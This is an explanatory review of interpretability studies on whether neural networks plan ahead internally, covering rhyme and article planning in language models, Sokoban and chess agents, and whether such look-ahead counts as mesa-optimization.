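In attribution graphs for the 14B model, features for "accountant" are already active at the word "is". They appear to activate other features that raise the output score of "an". To check this, Hanna and Ameisen set the noun features to zero in sentences that the models had completed correctly, and the probability of "an" fell. In sentences that the models had got wrong, multiplying the noun features by five raised that probability sharply. Multiplying randomly chosen features had no such effect. The interventions had little effect on sentences that call for "a", probably because the models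 write "a" by default.

The "accountant" feature might raise the score of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers changed the noun features while keeping all other features at their usual values, which left only the direct path to the output. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the noun features hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features, such as those that promote "an".

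A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single phrase, in which case it could write "an" without planning ahead. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also use features for the number when they choose the verb in "there is 1 dog", which is much less likely to be a stored phrase. They found such features mainly for small numbers, so this reply covers only part of the number test.

The ability doesn't carry over evenly to other languages. In Spanish, the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. They wrote "la" correctly at most 60% of the time, had few features for the planned noun, and hardly responded to interventions. Chinese uses measure words between a number and a noun, much as English uses "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Swapping the noun features between ten Chinese examples produced the expected measure word in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52.2% in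 the strongest. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn to plan case by case rather than by one general method.

Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and wrote questions that call for each one. For each pair they computed a steering vector

s = 1.5 × (average h for the target noun − average h for the original noun)

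where h is the model's activation at one token near the end of the question. Adding s at that token made the target noun more common in the answers. It also shifted the article to fit the target noun, although the article comes first. This happened in all 23 models. But when the question clearly called for the original noun, steering produced the target noun far less often than a question written for it did.

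A small test on Gemma-3-27B extends this to a verb and a number. The prompt says that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, then asks how many are left, and the answer begins "Now there". Steering at the question mark toward the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. To check whether the wrong verb alone caused the wrong number, the researchers inserted "is" without steering, and the model never wrote "1". The steering therefore affected the planned number as well as the verb.

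This control is important because larger Qwen-3 models behave differently. When Hanna and Ameisen gave them the wrong verb, the models often changed the number to fit it. The keys prompt is also an unusually good case, since steering changed the number in at most 9% of answers across the whole test.

### Plans in code

Nainani and colleagues applied their rule to the first 60 problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B solves in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python programming problems. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not clearly label the other 36. Their procedure excludes cases where the later token already appears in the prompt, since the model might be copying it, and cases where suppressing the feature makes the output nonsense.

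One problem asks for a list of pairs sorted by the second element. Python numbers elements from 0, so the second is element 1, as in `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. When the model was about to write the comma after `marks`, a feature already pointed to "1". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so "1" never appeared and the program sorted the pairs incorrectly. The model had written the comma because the sort key was to follow.

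Another case is less convincing. The model computes the n-th tetrahedral number with the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Suppressing features for the "2" in this formula led it to write a recursive program that fails. The earliest of these features is in layer 0, on the word "find" in the instructions. The activations there depend only on the text up to "find", which doesn't yet describe what to find, so they can't contain a plan for this particular formula. The feature may make "2" more likely in general, and suppressing such a feature could pass both parts of the rule.

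A third problem asks for the largest number that a list of digits can form. The model's program starts with `digits.sort()`. A feature for "sort" is active in layer 17 after the model has read the whole problem, just before it writes `digits`. Suppressing this feature made the program begin with `max_num =` and never sort the list. This is better evidence of a plan because the feature is active late enough to depend on the task and affects the word before "sort".

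The researchers then gave the same problems to the base model. It solved all 11 that the instruction-tuned model had solved by improvising, but only 7 of the 13 that involved planning. The instruction-tuned model solved all 24 because the researchers had chosen problems that it solves. The planning problems may also be harder for reasons unrelated to planning.

On the tetrahedral problem, the base model had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, 1 + 2(n − 1). Suppressing the minus-sign features gave the correct formula. On the digits problem, the base model aimed for "max" and never sorted. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice of plan but doesn't create the ability to plan. The sparse autoencoder was trained on the base model, so it may describe the instruction-tuned model less accurately.

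The small model that improvises the carrot rhyme seems to plan in some programming tasks, so a result from one couplet may not generalize. The researchers found no clear rule for when it plans and when it improvises.

### Looking back for the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen tested couplet completion using 985 first lines on 43 topics. Qwen-3-14B completed about 60% of them with a correct rhyme, or 80% if only the vowels had to match.

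At the end of the first line, the larger models have features for the sounds of its last word, such as the vowel and final consonant of "stayed". They then write most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending become active. These lead attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy the sound features forward, which raises the scores of rhyming words such as "laid".

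To test for forward planning, the researchers weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a substantial effect given that the 14B model rhymes correctly only 60% of the time without intervention.

To test for backward planning, the researchers took two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written while the model was steered toward a new rhyme, and removed the last word from each. They then steered the model toward the new rhyme and let it finish both versions. If the steered version had set up the new rhyme, the model should have completed it with that rhyme more often. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both.

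The words in the middle of the line changed, and in the 8B and 14B models they changed more than they do from ordinary random sampling. The rhyme features therefore affect the middle of the line, but the new words don't seem to lead to the new rhyme any better than the old ones.

Hanna and Ameisen did find signs of planning over shorter distances. A feature for "night" sometimes becomes active before the model writes "in the night". When they strengthened such features while a model was continuing a children's story, it sometimes wrote phrases like "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". But even with the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs made sense and contained the chosen word, with the preceding words adapted to it. These features appear in only a small minority of couplets.

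### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Maar and colleagues found evidence of backward planning in couplets too, including in Qwen-3 models. They chose ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ight" and "-ing", and wrote 105 first lines for each with the help of Claude. They used 85 of the lines for each sound to compute steering vectors between pairs of sounds, with the same method as for the nouns, and tested the vectors on the other 20.

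Steering on the last word of the first line worked in every model. Except in the models that were worst at rhyming, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

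To test whether the second line prepares for its rhyme, the researchers removed its last word and had each model fill it in without seeing the first line. Every model still chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, even though it had no earlier rhyme to match. When the line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models chose that rhyme about as often as they chose the original rhyme for unsteered lines.

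The test measures whether the words before the rhyme suit it, but not when the model began choosing them to do so. A line like "Soaring above bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely, but the model could have begun preparing for "light" only one or two words before the end. Another measure compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without steering at every point in the line. In one couplet by Gemma-3-27B, steering changed the most likely next word right after the line's first word, so the rhyme can affect word choice early in the line.

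In Gemma-2-9B, the team traced much of the effect to two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31. In four couplets, giving only these heads the activations they have under steering reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect on the choice of a word within the second line. Throughout the second line, the heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they usually affect the output only toward the end of the second line. This resembles the late copying that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3.

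The models seem to plan mostly the sound of a rhyme. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between two words with the same rhyme, "night" and "light", the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, has features for particular words that are active at the line break. The researchers suggest that planning a particular word may develop only in larger models.

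### Readable information that the model doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, two Stanford researchers focused on the line break, where Haiku stores its candidate rhymes. They tested 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word that ends the second line, which comes on average about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes that look eight tokens ahead do no better than guessing common words. On couplets, probes in the largest models did much better, and those on the line break beat those on the first token of the second line, although that token is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, this lead grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3, the lead was too small to distinguish from zero in the smaller models but clear in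 the largest model of each family.

The line break comes straight after the rhyme word, so attention may copy the word's sound to the line break without any later computation using it. To test this, the researchers patched activations between first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear", and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the last word of the other first line.

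Patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in most models, but patching the line break changed it only in Gemma-3-27B. When the researchers patched all layers at the line break at once, Gemma-3-27B followed the new rhyme in 67% of cases, and no other model exceeded 7%. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in the study, followed it in only 2%. Probes could decode the rhyme from Llama's activations at the line break, but the model took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

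In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word changes the rhyme until around layer 30, while patching the line break does little. After that, patching the last word loses its effect, and patching the line break at layer 33 changes the rhyme in 63% of cases. The researchers call this shift a handoff.

They then looked for the attention heads that copy the rhyme to the line break. At the line break, one head in layer 30 gives the last word 99% of its attention. But patching one head at a time had no measurable effect, and neither did patching the three heads that attend most to the last word. Patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, changed the rhyme in 46% of cases.

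This experiment doesn't establish where the five heads got the new rhyme, since the whole model was running on the other line when the researchers recorded their outputs. A stricter version isolates the path:

1. The researchers run the original line with only the last word's activations replaced, and save what the five heads then write at the line break.
2. They run the original line again without that change, and insert only the saved outputs of the five heads.

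Patching the five heads changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, which is 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Patching random heads had no effect. Adding more heads reduced the effect, which fell to 32% with 15 heads.

The estimates are imprecise because the experiment uses only five pairs of lines. At layer 33, the rate varied between 40% and 90% from pair to pair. The prompts also include the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and the researchers score only the final rhyme. The experiment therefore tests forward planning but leaves open whether the information at the line break shapes the words that lead to the rhyme.

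Hanna and Ameisen report a similar gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduces a new animal. Probes on the last token of the prompt could often predict which animal the model would choose. In Llama-3-8B, the probes' F1 score averaged between 0.6 and 0.7 across four common animals. When the researchers replaced the last token's activations in every layer with those from a prompt that led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept its original choice.

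The researchers don't think the models plan the animal, because the preceding words rarely prepare for it. In one example, the model introduces "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" could describe many animals. However, the intervention changed only one position, so the model could also have worked out the animal again from the first sentence and reached the same result.

Earlier reports of planning in language models often relied on reading information out of the models' activations. Maar and colleagues cite several, including a 2024 study by Men and co-authors on block-stacking problems. More recent work compresses a model's activations into short codes and measures how much information these share with its later output. The codes contain information about output further ahead on some tasks than on others, and they also contain information about correct continuations that the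 model doesn't write. A model must hold several continuations at once to search among them, but these measurements don't show whether it compares them.

### Why the studies disagree

The table gives the main results side by side.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features for later tokens | Planning in 13 of 60 coding problems and improvisation in 11; the carrot couplet is improvised |
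| Hanna and Ameisen, articles | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Features for the coming noun | The noun affects the article; only the 14B model reliably writes "an" |
| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | New rhyme in about 40% of cases at 8B and 14B; little backward planning |
| Maar and colleagues, questions | 23 models, 1B to 32B | One token near the end of the question | The article shifts to fit the new noun in all 23 |
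| Maar and colleagues, couplets | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word of the first line, or the line break | Last word works in all 23; line break works well only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word of the first line, or the line break | Line break affects the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B |

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, while the Stanford researchers find a planning site at the line break in only one of 14 models. Their measurements mostly agree, but they disagree about what an effect at the last word means. Both groups could change the rhyme by intervening at the last word in nearly all their models, and both found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and little or none in Qwen-3 or Llama.

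Suppose a model reads a line that ends in "brick", and an experimenter steers the activations on "brick" toward words that rhyme with "pain". The model may then process the line as if it had ended in "pain". Even a model that doesn't plan would look back at this word when it needed a rhyme and write something like "rain", so the change in rhyme alone doesn't show planning. Steering the activations on the line break is a better test because the line break has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must come from the model's own processing. For the models that respond only to steering at the last word, the case for planning depends on the changes in the middle of the line.

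Another possible cause is the type of intervention. Steering adds a signal that can be stronger than normal, while patching substitutes one of the usual strength, so steering might produce effects that patching doesn't. The Stanford researchers checked this by repeating their test with steering vectors on the three largest models. Steering at the line break changed the rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases in Gemma-3-27B, more than patching had, and did almost nothing in the other two. The method seems to affect the size of the effect more than which models show it.

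The two teams that tested backward planning in couplets also measured it differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model toward the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which may have hidden a small contribution from the line's earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, so the last word could depend only on the words before it. Their test is more sensitive, but it also counts setting up a short phrase at the end of the line as planning. Hanna and Ameisen's "in the night" examples suggest that Qwen-3 sometimes improvises most of a line and then sets up its last two or three words. A model that does this would fail Hanna and Ameisen's test but could pass the other.

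Even Gemma-3-27B doesn't need the line break to plan a rhyme. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to the line break, the model still rhymed and planned well. The same was true when they blocked only the last word of the first line, but blocking both made the model fail. The model can evidently take the rhyme from either place. Patching a different rhyme into the line break still changes the output because it supplies a wrong answer, while blocking the line break lets the model use the last word instead.

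### Model size and instruction tuning

Larger models plan better on several of these tests. In Qwen-3, correct use of "an" rises steadily with size, and boosting noun features in the 4B and 8B models can lead them to the right article. When these two models fail, far fewer noun features are active than when they succeed. The connections from the noun to the article already exist, so the models seem to fail because they don't activate the plan. Maar and colleagues also found higher scores in larger models, with some evidence of planning even at 1B.

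Size alone doesn't explain where the plan is stored. Gemma-2-9B responds to steering at the line break, but the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. The Stanford researchers don't know whether the architecture or the training of Gemma-3-27B accounts for the difference.

The available tools also limit the comparison. Hanna and Ameisen had transcoders only for Qwen-3 models up to 14B, and Nainani and colleagues studied a 2B model partly because sparse autoencoders were available for all its layers. Neither team could look for planning features in Gemma-3-27B, the only open model that the Stanford study found to rely on the line break, so nobody has yet shown whether that model represents particular candidate words at the line break, as Haiku does.

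The effect of instruction tuning depends on the task. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models rhyme better and score higher on most of their planning measures. Hanna and Ameisen found that base models with at least 1.7B parameters were slightly better at choosing "an", while instruction-tuned models were much better at choosing "is". They suggest that the difference comes from the training data, because sentences that call for "an" resemble ordinary text and the dog problems resemble the mathematics common in instruction tuning.

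## Which kinds of training produce look-ahead

The evidence for look-ahead comes from networks trained on three different signals. The Sokoban agent learned from rewards, Leela's policy from the results of an external search, and the language models from the next token of existing text. Instruction tuning adjusts a language model that has already learned most of its abilities this way. Only the Sokoban agent was trained on outcomes in the strict sense.

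### Rewards without examples

Taufeeque and colleagues rewarded their Sokoban agent with 1 point for each box placed and 10 for finishing the level, minus 0.1 per step. An agent that solves a typical four-box level in 30 steps earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. One that places three boxes, traps the fourth and wanders until the 120-step limit in their tests gets 3 − 12 = −9, and you can't tell from either total which push was the mistake.

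An actor–critic method deals with this by training two outputs of the same network. The actor is the policy π, and the critic is an estimate V of the reward still to come. After an action a that leads from situation s to situation s′ and earns reward r, the method computes

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Training then reduces −A · ln π(a | s), which makes the action more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also moves V(s) closer to the reward that actually followed.

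If the agent pushes a box onto a nearby target but blocks a corridor, the push might earn 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 points while the critic's estimate falls from 8 to 2. Ignoring the discount, the advantage A is 0.9 + 2 − 8 = −5.1, so training makes the push less likely despite its positive reward. IMPALA, the algorithm that Taufeeque and colleagues used, also combines rewards from several steps and corrects for the copies of the agent that play lagging behind the copy that learns.

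This procedure never shows the agent a plan to copy, so Sokoban is the best evidence that reward alone can produce look-ahead, at least in a network whose memory has the same layout as the puzzle. The layout probably helped, since an agent with an ordinary LSTM memory gained nothing from extra thinking time.

### Copying the results of a search

Leela's policy had a target for every position. According to Sandmann and colleagues, the games in its training data come from engines playing themselves, with a tree search choosing each move. The share of the search's visits that each move receives becomes the target. If N(m) is the number of visits to move m and p(m) is the probability that the network gives it, training minimizes the cross-entropy

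target(m) = N(m) / (total visits)

loss = −Σ target(m) · ln p(m)

For example, suppose the search spends 70% of its visits on a knight sacrifice, 20% on a capture and 10% on a retreat, and the network gives these moves probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. The loss is about 1.83, and it falls to its minimum of about 0.80 when the network's probabilities match the visit shares.

The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from games generated by an earlier Leela model, not from its own. In the usual AlphaZero loop, a better network improves the search, which then supplies better training targets. Jenner and colleagues consider the two objectives similar because the network learns to match a search in both.

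A search had therefore already looked ahead from every position in Leela's training data. Leela had to reach the same answer in a single pass, and computing anything about later moves would help. This is weaker evidence than the Sokoban results that look-ahead arises without a teacher. But the targets contain only the share of visits each move received, not the lines the search examined, so Leela could not have copied the search step by step. Training still had to produce the heads that trace piece movements and the head that carries information back from the 3rd move.

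Leela was also trained partly on outcomes, since its other output learns to predict the final result of the game. Nobody has separated the two outputs' contributions to the look-ahead.

Training Leela to match a search's answers also gave it a bias toward quiet moves that can override its look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues ask whether this kind of training can produce networks that reliably choose a solution they have computed over a habitual response.

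### How a later word trains an earlier position

A language model's loss is the sum of its errors on each next token. If ℓ(j) is the error at position j, the adjustment to the weights follows

gradient = Σ over i, Σ over j ≥ i of ∂ℓ(j) / ∂θ(i)

where θ(i) stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i. (The weights are the same everywhere, but the formula keeps track of where each adjustment comes from.) The terms with j = i improve the prediction of the next token. The terms with j > i change the computation at one position to reduce the error at a later one, and they exist because later positions read earlier activations through attention. In the carrot couplet, an error on "rabbit" can adjust what the model computes at the line break, although the token that follows the line break is "His".

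This route is one possible explanation for why activations contain information about later words. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the current token, and does so because it will help later. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the current token, which also happens to help later.

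"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests whether models compute features specifically for later tokens (pre-caching) or whether the features useful for the current token also happen to help later ones (breadcrumbs). To separate the two, it trains "myopic" models without the gradient terms that carry the loss at a later token back to activations at earlier tokens. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never shapes them for later use. The difference between its loss and that of an ordinary model, the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

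They first built a task that makes pre-caching valuable. At each position n, the network receives a random number x(n) and a signal that selects one of two tasks. With probability p it has to output

sin(10·x(n−1)) + sin(10·x(n−2)) + … + sin(10·x(n−10))

and otherwise it only has to repeat x(n). Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer transformer. It is much easier to compute one sine at each position, where the network has no use for it yet, and add them up later.

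| p | Chance that a given sine is never needed | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The losses are divided by p, and a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26. The ordinary networks learned to prepare the sines even when 90% of them would never be used. Linear probes found sin(10·x(n)) after the first layer at position n and the earlier sines only after the second layer, as expected if the networks used this strategy. The probes could not have computed the sines from x, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship.

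Multiplication gives a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of five or ten. Padding zeros are trivial to predict, so a model can use those positions to prepare the answer. With the longer padding, the ordinary model did better, but the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers dropped from 39% to 5%, probably in part because longer inputs make it harder for attention to find the right digits.

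Ordinary text showed much less pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design from scratch and got these losses:

- 3.28 with ordinary training
- 3.40 with myopic training
- 5.33 for a model that cannot read earlier positions at all

The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. Wu and colleagues also trained a model that predicts only the next token while reading the ordinary model's earlier activations. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens barely worsens the ordinary model's prediction of the current one. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do with text.

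Larger models seem to pre-cache more. In Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upward. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar trend for planned words in Qwen-3. But the Pythia experiments started from weights produced by ordinary training and used passages of only 64 tokens. Both choices could make the gap look smaller than it is, since a myopic model may keep some of the pre-caching it began with, and a short passage leaves little room to prepare for distant words.

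Pre-caching differs from look-ahead. A sine stored for later use doesn't represent a future action, and look-ahead can develop without pre-caching. A model that has to choose between "a" and "an" before "accountant" predicts the article better if it already represents the noun, so the error on the current token is enough to train this kind of planning. The same applies to much human writing. Someone who writes a couplet often chooses the rhyme early, and a model that guesses the rhyme will better predict the words before it. Representing "rabbit" at the line break looks more like pre-caching, because it hardly helps to predict the next word, "His".

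Look-ahead depends on the training task as well as the loss. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained to write strings from a formal grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens. Models trained to find paths held a comparatively large amount of information about tokens further ahead, whether the loss covered only the next token or several at once. These measurements can't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs.

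### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Since about 2024, developers have further trained many language models based on outcomes, usually on problems whose answers a program can check. In a common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with its reasoning. Training raises the probability of every token in attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers it in the others. As with the Sokoban agent, nothing marks individual steps as correct, but the language model starts with whatever look-ahead it learned from text.

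Sandmann and colleagues compare this to Leela's training. The model's attempts amount to a search through possible chains of reasoning, and training teaches the model to reproduce the successful ones.

No published study appears to measure a language model's internal plans, or how far ahead they reach, before and after outcome training. The closest work on planning is by Nainani and colleagues and by Hanna and Ameisen, who compare base and instruction-tuned models. But instruction tuning usually combines imitation of written answers with rewards, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of outcome training.

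In the closest before-and-after study of internals, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train three small language models on tic-tac-toe and examined them at intervals during training. The trained models chose the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setting, compared with 0.4% to 8% for the original models using the same answer format.

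Nagar and Tan then trained probes on a middle layer of the best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. One probe classified the strategic situation, such as a forced block or a guaranteed win, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.861 before training and 0.856 after. Probes for whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed were perfect before training. Training did change how strongly each property shaped the activations, and the stage of the game became much more prominent. The researchers conclude that training reorganized information the model already had and added no strategic concepts.

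This is limited evidence against the idea that outcome training creates look-ahead. The researchers read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they would have missed look-ahead that develops while it writes. Tic-tac-toe also needs little planning. The reward came from comparing one move with the result of an exhaustive search of the game, so it is closer to Leela's target than to Sokoban's rewards.

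Chess gives a better test of outcomes, though only at the level of behaviour. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters in three stages:

1. The models learned to predict the moves of human games.
2. They learned to write out several possible continuations of a puzzle, arranged as a tree, before giving a solution. An earlier model had supplied the continuations.
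3. They received a reward of 1 if every move of their solution was right and 0 otherwise.

On easy puzzles, the reward stage mostly made the models more likely to play correct moves that they already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the chance of correct moves that the models had almost never played, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. The models solved more puzzles on the first attempt, but the larger models' chance of finding a solution in 16 attempts barely changed. This suggests that the reward mostly improved how the models choose among solutions they could already find. Shen and colleagues analysed the moves and the written lines, so their results don't show whether the models also compute further ahead internally.

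Research on mathematics points in the same direction. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mostly selects and refines reasoning patterns from pretraining, and reported no new ones. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared the features of a base model with those of versions trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning. Imitation produced specialized features that settled early, while reinforcement learning changed features more gradually and kept most of the base model's structure. Neither result concerns plans directly, but if plans behave like other features, outcome training probably strengthens or redirects those a model learned from text.

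Outcome training might also add a value estimate, since actor–critic methods train one explicitly. GRPO has no critic, but Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found signs of a similar estimate in models that had learned from checked answers. They trained a probe to predict whether an answer would be right from the activations before the model begins it. The probe worked about as well when it read less than 1% of a layer's activations as when it read all of them.

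To see whether the model needs these numbers, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers tested one at a time. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen values left accuracy at 74.6%. In layer 2, zeroing the top 1% hardly affected accuracy on questions that require only factual recall. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the selected numbers may just be unusually large. The drop in accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses these numbers as an estimate of success.

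Xu and colleagues found similar value-predicting numbers in two general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. The positions of these numbers also overlapped more than chance would predict in two models that different teams had trained by reinforcement learning from the same Qwen base. Both models may have inherited the estimate from the base, but Xu and colleagues did not compare either model with the base.

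## Whether the findings show optimization inside the weights

Training searches for weights that score well, so every trained network is the product of optimization, but the network itself may or may not optimize anything when it runs. "Optimization inside the weights" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

### Stored answers, a running search and an internal objective

The weights may only store what a search outside the network found. This is at least partly true of Leela, because its policy learned to match how an external search divided its visits among moves. To support the claim that the weights store search results, researchers only have to show that the network's choices agree with those of the search in cases like the ones it trained on.

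The weights may instead encode a search that runs on each new input. For a situation s, the network would generate a set of candidate plans P(s), give each a score J, and take the best:

chosen plan = the p in P(s) with the highest J(p)

The evidence this needs is the same as for any claim of search: a rejected candidate whose score affects the choice.

Finally, that search may serve an objective that the network represents separately from the candidates. The score then depends on a goal g as well as on the plan:

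chosen plan = the p in P(s) with the highest J(p, g)

The claim that a network performs optimization inside its weights needs the most evidence. Researchers have to locate the network's internal objective, replace it with a different one, and show that the network then picks plans that suit the new objective without further training. The network must also use the objective to choose, since it could compute an accurate estimate of future reward that has no effect on its actions.

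A commenter on the chess study proposed an experiment to tell stored answers from a running search. A network would learn two tasks, choosing the best move and predicting whether a position leads to a forced mate. The examples for predicting mates would omit one type of mating combination that the examples for choosing moves include. The network should still predict these mates if it follows its own moves to the end, but not if it relies on stored patterns. Jenner expected the result to depend on how narrow the missing type is and how much computation the two tasks share. Jenner sees a continuous range between narrow pattern recognition and a general algorithm, with Leela probably somewhere in the middle.

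### The 2019 definition, part by part

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't run such a search. The optimizer is the person who searched possible designs for one that works.

They separate three kinds of objective:

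- The **base objective** is what training selects for, such as the Sokoban agent's reward.
- The **mesa-objective** is the criterion that the trained system actively uses to choose among its options, if it has one.
- The **behavioural objective** is the one that an observer would infer from what the system does.

Every system has a behavioural objective, although it may be trivial. A bottle cap's might assign 1 to doing what it does and 0 to anything else. An observer could therefore describe the Sokoban agent as maximizing its reward even if nothing inside the network scored its options.

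Some networks meet the definition by design. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, an agent whose designers built a tree search into the network, and suggest that training could produce a similar algorithm in a network without a built-in search. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses the term "mesa-optimizer" more loosely, for a model that performs an optimization by itself, for example by planning, instead of memorizing a good output for each situation. This definition does not specify how explicit the objective has to be, and the Sokoban agent meets it easily.

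The stricter definition gives a more mixed result:

| Part of the definition | Leela | Sokoban agent | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches a space of candidates | Partly. In a few hundred selected puzzles, the activations seem to hold continuations for two first moves at once | Yes. The network builds alternative routes for one box and drops some of them | Partly. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings for one line |
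| Represents an objective explicitly | Not shown. Leela estimates who will win, but the experiments don't show that this estimate determines the move | Disputed. Path activations rank the routes, but they don't measure reward | Not shown. A rhyme limits which words are suitable, which falls short of a rule for scoring them |
| Selects by that objective | Not shown. Move scores compete at the output, and late layers can overrule the look-ahead | Partly. The network selects one square at a time, with a built-in bias between directions | Not shown. The experiments identify no step that compares the candidates |

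Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but notes that it could instead examine one promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on a move that looks safe. This would be look-ahead without a search. Leela's late preference for quiet moves makes the idea plausible, though in the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, Leela chose the quiet move even when the promising line worked.

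Jenner also thinks it quite unlikely that Leela has a compact representation of its objective that someone could edit. This is one reason Jenner considers the chess result interesting as science but only mildly useful for AI safety. The usual safety concerns about learned search apply to systems with such a representation, and the researchers on the chess project never expected to find one.

A reader suggested that researchers might learn what a future system intends from the plans it represents. Jenner agreed that this might not require an explicit objective, but said the methods used on Leela are far from being able to do it. The results so far do not show whether Leela tries to win or pursues some other aim that usually goes along with winning. The team also knew which line to look for because stronger chess programs could supply it, which will often not be possible outside games.

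### The claim that the Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimizer

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have settled whether "agentic mesa-optimizers exist". Their evidence is the Sokoban agent, which they say has an internal planning process and a learned value function. They say this value function differs from the one the training reward would produce, but describe the difference as benign.

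For the planning process, they list four parts that a search algorithm needs:

1. A representation of states, meaning possible situations.
2. A transition model, which determines the states that an action can lead to.
3. A heuristic that decides which states to explore next.
4. A value function that picks a plan once the search ends.

At each step, the standard search algorithm A* explores the state with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance left, and it then chooses a finished path by its length.

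The Sokoban agent has something that corresponds to a state representation, a transition model, a heuristic and a value function. Its path channels represent part of the state, and its extension kernels supply part of the transition model. The strengths of these kernels act as the heuristic, since they cause a route to be extended straight ahead before any turn.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a Q function, which reinforcement learning uses to estimate how good an action is in a given situation:

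Q(s, a) = expected total of the later rewards after taking action a in situation s

They base the comparison on how evidence from targets and obstacles spreads along a route and how the network uses the activations to choose between routes.

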